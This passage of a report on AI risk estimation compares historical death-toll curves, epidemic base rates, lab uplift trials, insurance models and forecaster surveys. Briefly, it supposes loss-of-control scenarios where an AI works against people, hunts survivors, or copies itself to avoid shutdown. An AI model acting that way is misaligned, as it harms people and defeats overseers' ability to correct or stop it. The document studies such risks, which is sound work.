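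| Infrastructure failure | Mostly | Not if many sites rely on one AI model | Partly, because responders need power and phones too | No |
| Accident with AI-run equipment | Yes | Yes for one machine, no for a fault shared by many | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | Unknown | No | No, because the AI may work against them | Only if the AI uses a means such as disease |

Whether past war deaths can be extrapolated to AI-caused wars depends on what AI changes. If AI only makes wars start more often, the historical tail of deaths per war still applies. But more frequent wars might also cause deaths outside the wars themselves. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that more frequent wars between smaller powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, partly because AI could help terrorists plan. This is an expert judgment, not an estimate from data, but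 a curve of war deaths would leave out any such terrorism deaths.

Estimating the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic requires two reference classes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares such an epidemic with the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and infected 17 others. The attacker's intent is similar, but the death toll is a poor guide because anthrax rarely passes from person to person. Natural epidemics face similar limits on spread but involve no attacker. It therefore makes sense to estimate the frequency of human-caused epidemics from what is known about attackers and laboratories, and their size from the record of natural epidemics.

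Loss of control is the kind of AI harm that least resembles past catastrophes. Even if an AI killed people with a familiar disease, it could keep hunting down survivors after an ordinary epidemic would have died out, so the same cause of death would not imply the same probability of extreme death tolls.

### A historical baseline and what AI adds

Where a hazard has a record, forecasters can estimate the risk without AI and then estimate how much AI adds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this in six steps. They choose a scenario, break it into parts they can measure, estimate each part without AI, pick tests of AI ability that bear on those parts, ask experts how much a system with that ability would change each part, and combine the answers by simulation. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

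yearly risk = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

The baseline relies mostly on data, such as past attack rates and incident reports, though experts fill the gaps. The AI effect relies mostly on judgment, because experts have to decide what a measured test score means outside the test. Murray and colleagues asked experts how likely a criminal group with access to an AI system is to succeed at a given step, if a particular coding task is the hardest the system can solve. Because suitable experts are scarce, the researchers also tried using language models in place of experts.

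Researchers developed the method for cyberattacks, which have many past cases. As a check, they secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. An expert on engineered pandemics would have far fewer past cases to check a false number against.

Loss of control does not fit the method because, as Murray and colleagues note in passing, it has no baseline. Without AI, the rate at which people lose control of AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any AI effect still gives zero. Its probability has to be added separately, like q in the mixture model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, that loss of control has no historical analogues from which to build a full list of scenarios.

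Baselines are also getting harder to measure for the hazards that have them. Once attackers use AI routinely, nobody will be able to observe how often attacks succeed without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may then have to rely on experiments with recruited participants.

Another difficulty with the multiplication is that AI abilities tend to improve together. Suppose an attack has three steps, and AI makes each step either five times as likely to succeed or no more likely, with even odds. If the three effects are independent, AI multiplies the attack's chance of success by 27 on average. If AI helps with either all three steps or none, the average is 63. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume independence, but the assumption can be justified for few of them.

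Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when losses have a heavy tail. Their experts give a range for the average loss rather than for the full distribution, so the method leaves out rare, enormous losses. They recommend modelling tail risks separately, but this does not solve the problem of extrapolation.

### An epidemic example

Epidemics can serve as a worked example because there is both a historical record of them and published estimates of AI's effect on them. Cirillo and Taleb's list shows about one epidemic a decade between 1485 and 2000, and about a third of all the epidemics listed killed more than 200,000 people. That gives a natural base rate of roughly 3.5% a year for epidemics of that size.

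The rate of human-caused epidemics is an expert estimate. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. Applying the exceedance exponent of 0.62 for epidemics gives a chance of about 0.2% a year for 200,000 deaths. The same exponent implies that one in 170 epidemics above 200,000 deaths kills at least 10% of humanity.

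| AI's multiplier on human-caused epidemics | Yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic above 200,000 deaths | Yearly chance from all causes | Yearly chance that a human-caused epidemic kills at least 10% of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0.2% | 3.7% | 1 in 85,000 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 1 in 43,000 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1 in 17,000 |
| 7 | 1.4% | 4.9% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 50 | 10% | 13% | 1 in 1,700 |

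The multiplier applies only to human-caused epidemics. Applying a fivefold multiplier to all epidemics would give 18% a year instead of 4.5%. AI would have to make human-caused epidemics about 18 times as frequent to match the frequency of natural ones.

The multiplier of five comes from the same survey, where the median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI had certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The multiplier of seven comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. The number of graduates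 comes from data, but the share who would try to make a virus (well under one in a million) and the one-in-five chance that an attack becomes an epidemic are judgments informed by case studies and interviews. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model estimated a similar rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

The choice of tail distribution matters far more than the choice between these multipliers. Righetti gives a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths for an epidemic that takes off. If the tolls follow a lognormal distribution with that range, such an epidemic has about a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10% of humanity, compared with one in 170 on Cirillo and Taleb's curve. The two estimates would still differ by a factor of several thousand even if AI's effect were known exactly.

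### What the laboratory trials found

Randomised trials can replace some of the judgment about AI's effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public one (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters switched off.

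AI made no significant difference to how many people finished the core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI finished them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not detect a moderate effect, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

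Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), and the median prediction for the group with AI was 27%. The virologists overestimated the most. After respondents saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

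The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and newer evidence suggests that later ones would help more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 of 60 participants with AI as choosing the right DNA fragments. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method, often after bad advice from the models. Only 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% for the hands-on part, compared with 21% on the original count.

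Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 participants had received correct advice, and the 31 who chose badly had been as good at laboratory work as the other 29, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is a rough upper estimate for one task, since those 31 may have been worse at laboratory work. But it weakens the view that a lack of hands-on skill would keep AI's effect small.

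Trials done only on computers show larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and suggests that AI may help more with analysis than with physical work. Most other trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how well two recent AI models help novices plan, but Reflection tested few people and none in a laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

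Even a precise trial would not give the multiplier in the epidemic example. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a related reason for caution: physical steps can keep an attack unlikely however much AI helps with information. Those steps limit the absolute risk, but not the factor by which AI multiplies it. If AI raises one step's chance of success from 10% to 50%, the whole attack becomes five times as likely, even if another step succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts. AI can multiply the risk less when the steps it helps with were already likely to succeed. If a step already succeeds half the time, AI can at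 most double its chance of success.

### Borrowing a curve and adding a heavier tail

A multiplier changes how often a harm happens but not the distribution of its sizes. AI might also change the sizes. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes using the distribution from a similar system without AI and adding a small chance of a much worse outcome.

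His example is a warehouse that replaces ordinary picking machines with AI-driven robots. With probability 1 − ε, the outcome of a task comes from a distribution fitted to data from the older machines. With probability ε, it comes from a generalised Pareto distribution with a positive shape parameter. Until there is data on the robots, ε and the shape parameter are expert judgments.

The extreme losses depend almost entirely on those two judgments. Suppose ε is 1%, the scale of the added tail is $1 million, and the older machines never cause a loss near $1 billion. The chance that a task causes a loss above $1 billion is then 1 in 25 million if the shape is 0.5, 1 in 100,000 if it is 1, and 1 in 4,500 if it is 2.

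Correcting an estimate of ε takes far fewer tasks than correcting an estimate of the shape. About 300 tasks without an extreme failure would rule out an ε above 1% with 95% confidence. But if ε were 1%, even 1,000 tasks would produce about ten extreme failures, too few to distinguish reliably between shapes of 0.5 and 2.

Perrier also describes a simpler version, which starts with the old curve unchanged and refits it as results from the AI system arrive. This avoids guessing about the tail, but it assumes that AI adds no danger until something goes wrong. That may be acceptable for warehouse delays, but in AI-assisted war a catastrophe could be the first evidence that the tail is heavier.

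### Underwriters and written scenarios

A loss curve from a past hazard can be applied to an AI harm only if the two are similar. *Dark Speculation* suggests a procedure for harms that resemble no past hazard. An agency writes a detailed scenario, and insurance underwriters estimate its probability and the losses it would cause. The underwriters update their estimates as real events occur, the agency publishes the results, and the cycle starts again with a new scenario. The procedure is meant to avoid what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the assumption that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

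The model for this is an exercise in which the US government asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. No such attack had happened, but the scenario specified the street corner, the size of the bomb and the wind. Insurers could combine those details with data on the buildings and workers they covered to estimate their losses, without having to estimate how likely the attack was.

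Under the proposed procedure for AI, underwriters would also have to estimate the probability, which for an unprecedented event would be almost pure judgment. They could still base their loss estimates partly on data if the scenario involved a known city or power grid. They would have much less to work with in a loss-of-control scenario, because the harm would depend on what the AI did next.

*Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the people who write scenarios separate from those who price them, so that the writers' fears do not determine the numbers. But adding up the scenarios leaves out every route to disaster that nobody has imagined. Jackson and colleagues report the same concern, that scenario-based models in general may give only a lower limit on the risk.

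The mathematics also requires a finite average loss. If the tail is as heavy as it is for past wars, this average depends strongly on the largest possible toll, which the underwriters would have to judge too.

### What insurers can see so far

Ordinary AI failures are common enough to count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. These figures come from data such as incident databases, lawsuits, message counts and spending, which the paper describes as too noisy for strong conclusions.

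Its warning about larger losses is a judgment based on individual cases, and nobody has fitted a statistical distribution to the largest of these losses. In 2022 the notable failure was an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims, which it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families were bringing wrongful-death suits against AI companies.

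Record losses could rise because incidents became more frequent, without the tail becoming heavier. If losses followed a power law with an exceedance exponent of 0.6, four times as many incidents would make the largest loss in a typical year about ten times as large, even if the distribution stayed the same. The concentration of suppliers is better evidence for correlated losses. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of customers at once.

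*Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none above that. Insurers can estimate losses from the smaller catastrophes by starting from events such as the CrowdStrike software failure of 2024, which cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. The paper compares the larger ones, which include AI-enabled bioterrorism and loss of control, to the September 11 attacks and the Covid-19 pandemic. Covid-19 is a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of an engineered epidemic. Neither event is much of a guide to loss of control, because people still controlled the response to both.

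## How published AI risk estimates use the historical record

Past death tolls play a small part in most published estimates of AI risk. A few writers combine historical base rates, others multiply the probabilities they assign to each step towards a disaster, and many of the best-known numbers are the median answers of a panel. The estimates differ in what they count as a disaster and the period they cover, so a 10% risk from one source can describe a much milder event than a 1% risk from another.

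Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, uses history most directly, combining base rates from species extinctions, past inventions and other threats. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps. According to Rose Hadshar's summary of AI forecasts, he gave a 65% chance that AI systems able to plan strategically become feasible by 2070, 80% that people have strong incentives to use them, 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% that some then seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage. The product is about 14%. Separating the steps shows where people disagree, but each probability is still an opinion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) chooses step probabilities to match published guesses, so its results don't independently support those guesses.

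Most of the panels come from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared experts with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues then brought together people who disagreed about AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer forecasts from a standing panel. Separately, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

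| Estimate | Method | Made in | Outcome | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Judgment after team debate | 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| Tournament | Judgment after team debate | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Judgment after eight weeks of discussion | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptics 0.12% |
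| Combined reference classes | Weighted averages of past cases | 2023 | Superhuman AI causes human extinction | 2070 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 |
| Survey of 272 experts | Three rounds of anonymous ratings | 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or comparable social harm | 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Standing expert panel | Judgment under a given scenario | 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

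### The arguments behind the 2022 forecasts

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The expert figures for AI are median forecasts from about 30 AI specialists. For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. This is weak evidence for the lower numbers, because superforecasters did better mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have discussed forecasts with each other at length.

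Each team also wrote a rationale, and these rationales relied more on how a catastrophe might happen than on how often one had happened. Some members of team 341 made the clearest appeal to history, arguing that the logistics of killing 10% of humanity made it very improbable given the base rate, and that extinction was very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". They did not name the past events behind that base rate in either passage. Because each team wrote its rationale jointly, readers cannot tell from the rationales whether experts or superforecasters relied more on the base rate.

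Other doubters pointed to people living in remote places. Team 344 noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, so to reduce the human population below 5,000, an AI would have to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. Those who expected more danger described engineered pathogens, nuclear war, attacks on supply chains and self-improving AI. Forecasters also used history to argue about timing. Some cited AI researchers' record of overoptimistic predictions, and others extrapolated from 78 years of improvement in computing.

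### The tail implied by the forecasts

Each pair of forecasts implies an exceedance exponent, a. Extinction would kill about ten times as many people as a catastrophe at the 10% threshold, so under a power law the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of extinction equals 10^a. The experts' forecasts to 2100 are 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, a ratio of 4, which gives an exponent of 0.60.

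| Hazard and group | By | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophes that end in extinction | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 1 in 18 | 1.24 |
| AI, experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 1 in 4.5 | 0.66 |
| AI, experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 | 0.60 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1 in 100 | 2.00 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 1 in 24 | 1.39 |
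| AI, superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 5.6 | 0.75 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 2100 | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 | 1.73 |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 2100 | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 | 2.74 |

For 2100, both groups' exponents for AI are close to the 0.5 to 0.65 that researchers have fitted to wars and other disasters. The forecasters are unlikely to have extended the historical curve to AI, however, because superforecasters did not apply such a heavy tail even to the hazards that have a record (last two rows). Cirillo and Taleb's curve for epidemics has an exponent of about 0.62, while the superforecasters' figures for natural pathogens imply 2.74. The superforecasters seem to have thought that wars and diseases run out of victims or momentum well before killing nearly everyone, and that AI is less likely to. They considered AI about half as likely as nuclear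 weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, but five times as likely to kill nearly everyone.

The superforecasters' exponent is 2 for forecasts to 2030 but only 0.75 for forecasts to 2100. This change also doesn't fit an extrapolation from a stationary record, which would give the same exponent for every deadline. The superforecasters probably expected the AI of the 2020s to be too weak to wipe out humanity and later systems to be more capable. The 2030 exponent is imprecise, because people tend to round very small probabilities to powers of ten.

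These exponents come from ratios of medians, which may not match anyone's view. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.002% and 5% respectively. Two of them think half of all catastrophes would end in extinction, and the other thinks one in 1,000 would. But the medians are 2% and 0.5%, which imply one in four. Any two probabilities also give an exponent, even if no power law connects them. The experts' 12% and 3% would be the same if they expected AI to kill either everyone or about 15% of humanity, with nothing in between.

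### Two sides with different precedents

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

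Both sides appealed to precedent. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinctions that have often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, and they were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the study suggested that they had little choice, since anyone predicting a break with precedent has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. This base rate, for arguments instead of deaths, is a fair reason for caution. But it counts against an argument only to the extent that each step is doubtful, and it doesn't show which steps in the concerned group's argument are weak.

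Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive this century explains almost none of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the concerned group gave 88%. If every AI catastrophe requires such a system, the risk once it exists is about 0.13% on the sceptics' figures and 23% on the concerned group's. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

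The groups nearly agreed about the risk over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This range of outcomes is much broader than extinction alone, so the 30% is not the sceptics' estimate of the chance that AI eventually kills everyone. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that sceptics tend to see the world as more resilient, and that the groups differ on how well they expect people to coordinate and regulate AI.

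The participants also looked for questions whose answers would settle the argument by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the answer to a top question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025 (volume 45, issue 12), according to Longterm Wiki.

### Combining reference classes

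Freitas-Groff's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 covers the first 50 years after superhuman AI appears, so it doesn't account for the chance that nobody builds it. The result depends heavily on how the classes are averaged. The weighted arithmetic mean is about 4%, more than a hundred times the weighted geometric mean of about 0.03%.

The death-toll record contributes very little to the higher figure. It is used mainly in power laws for biological attacks, one of which implies a 1 in 89,000 chance per year that bioterrorism kills eight billion people. The class containing these attacks, asteroids, supernovae and other known threats has an average risk of about 0.005% over 50 years. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the class of species that met a more capable competitor, where the average is 6.7%, over 1,000 times higher.

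The species figure depends heavily on which animals count as newly intelligent, and the fossil record cannot settle that. About half of all large-animal species died out after humans arrived, so if humans are the only relevant example, the base rate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also considers the other great apes, which have caused no known extinctions. Dividing the 50% by the eight great ape species gives 6.25%, and dividing it by 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

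Past inventions raise the same problem. Freitas-Groff assumes that before any evidence, the risk from a threatening invention could be anywhere between 0 and 1, with extra weight near both ends. After n such inventions without an extinction, the estimate becomes 1/(2n + 2). Grouping past inventions into ten broad categories gives 4.5%, while counting the same inventions individually, for a total of 91, gives 0.5%.

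Freitas-Groff also extrapolated from incidents in which AI systems had already caused harm. This is the most literal extension of a death-toll curve to AI in any of these estimates. At most a few dozen of the incidents involved deaths, and perhaps fewer than ten did. The normal and lognormal distributions put the yearly chance of eight billion deaths at effectively zero. Power laws put it between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 10,000, but the highest figure came from data that counted people whom AI had helped to repress as well as those it had killed. No distribution passed a test of fit. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise uninformative about extinction and adds that future systems will probably be more dangerous than those in the data.

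### Surveys with a lower threshold

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, assuming no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These numbers are far higher than the tournament's, but their threshold of a million deaths is only about one eight-hundredth of the tournament's. If the 21.5% referred only to deaths, an exceedance exponent of 0.6 would convert it to roughly a 0.4% chance of killing 10% of humanity, close to the 0.35% that tournament experts gave for 2030. The real figure should be lower, because the 21.5% also covers a financial loss of $100 billion or severe damage to democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may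 not be equally serious. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities together would count some outcomes more than once.

The standing panel's forecasts suggest that the survey's figures may be high even for these milder events. In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together, these forecasts imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 from any AI cause. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher probability to a single category of risk, with a much higher threshold for deaths. Part of the difference may be due to the survey counting social harms, and part to its reporting the mean answer, which a few high estimates can raise.

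The standing panel's forecasts also imply a much heavier tail than any fitted to past wars. A 62% chance of at least one event by 2050 corresponds to about one event on average. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.6, the chance that an event with at least 50 deaths kills at least 800 million people is about 1 in 21,000. Yet the panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% even if progress is slow, about 200 times higher than that curve implies, and at 5% if progress is rapid. The experts apparently expect the largest AI disasters to come from a different process than ordinary AI accidents, as in a mixture model.

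They also attributed a growing share of all catastrophic risk to AI, reaching about 30% by 2100 if progress is slow and two-thirds if it is rapid. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If so, part of the increase may come from reclassifying wars and epidemics that would have happened anyway.

### How well the forecasters have done

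By 2025, enough of the tournament's short-range questions had been resolved to check the participants' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* covers 38 of them. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the low forecasts are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

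Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. Accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Their success is therefore limited evidence for extrapolating from history to catastrophes, since a forecast of no change is accurate until the first catastrophe occurs.

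Newer forecasts of AI progress may also prove too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by the end of the year on software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. A model tested on 8 May had already reached that rate on tasks that take three hours and six minutes.

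Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's impact by more than experts have. Assuming AI will outperform most professionals at non-physical work this century, their median date for this is now 2047, compared with the experts' 2050.

Underestimating the speed of AI progress affects a risk forecast mainly by placing the arrival of dangerous systems too late. In the standing panel, the median risk of catastrophe by 2100 was 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, a gap about as large as the one between superforecasters and experts in 2022. But AI solving olympiad problems earlier than expected is weak evidence of whether an AI would try to kill people, or could reach the last survivors. A survey after the tournament helps to separate timing from lethality. Hadshar reports that among superforecasters who answered it, the median risk of human extinction from AI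 by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if they assumed that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. When both groups assumed arrival by 2070, the gap between them narrowed only from ninefold to sixfold.
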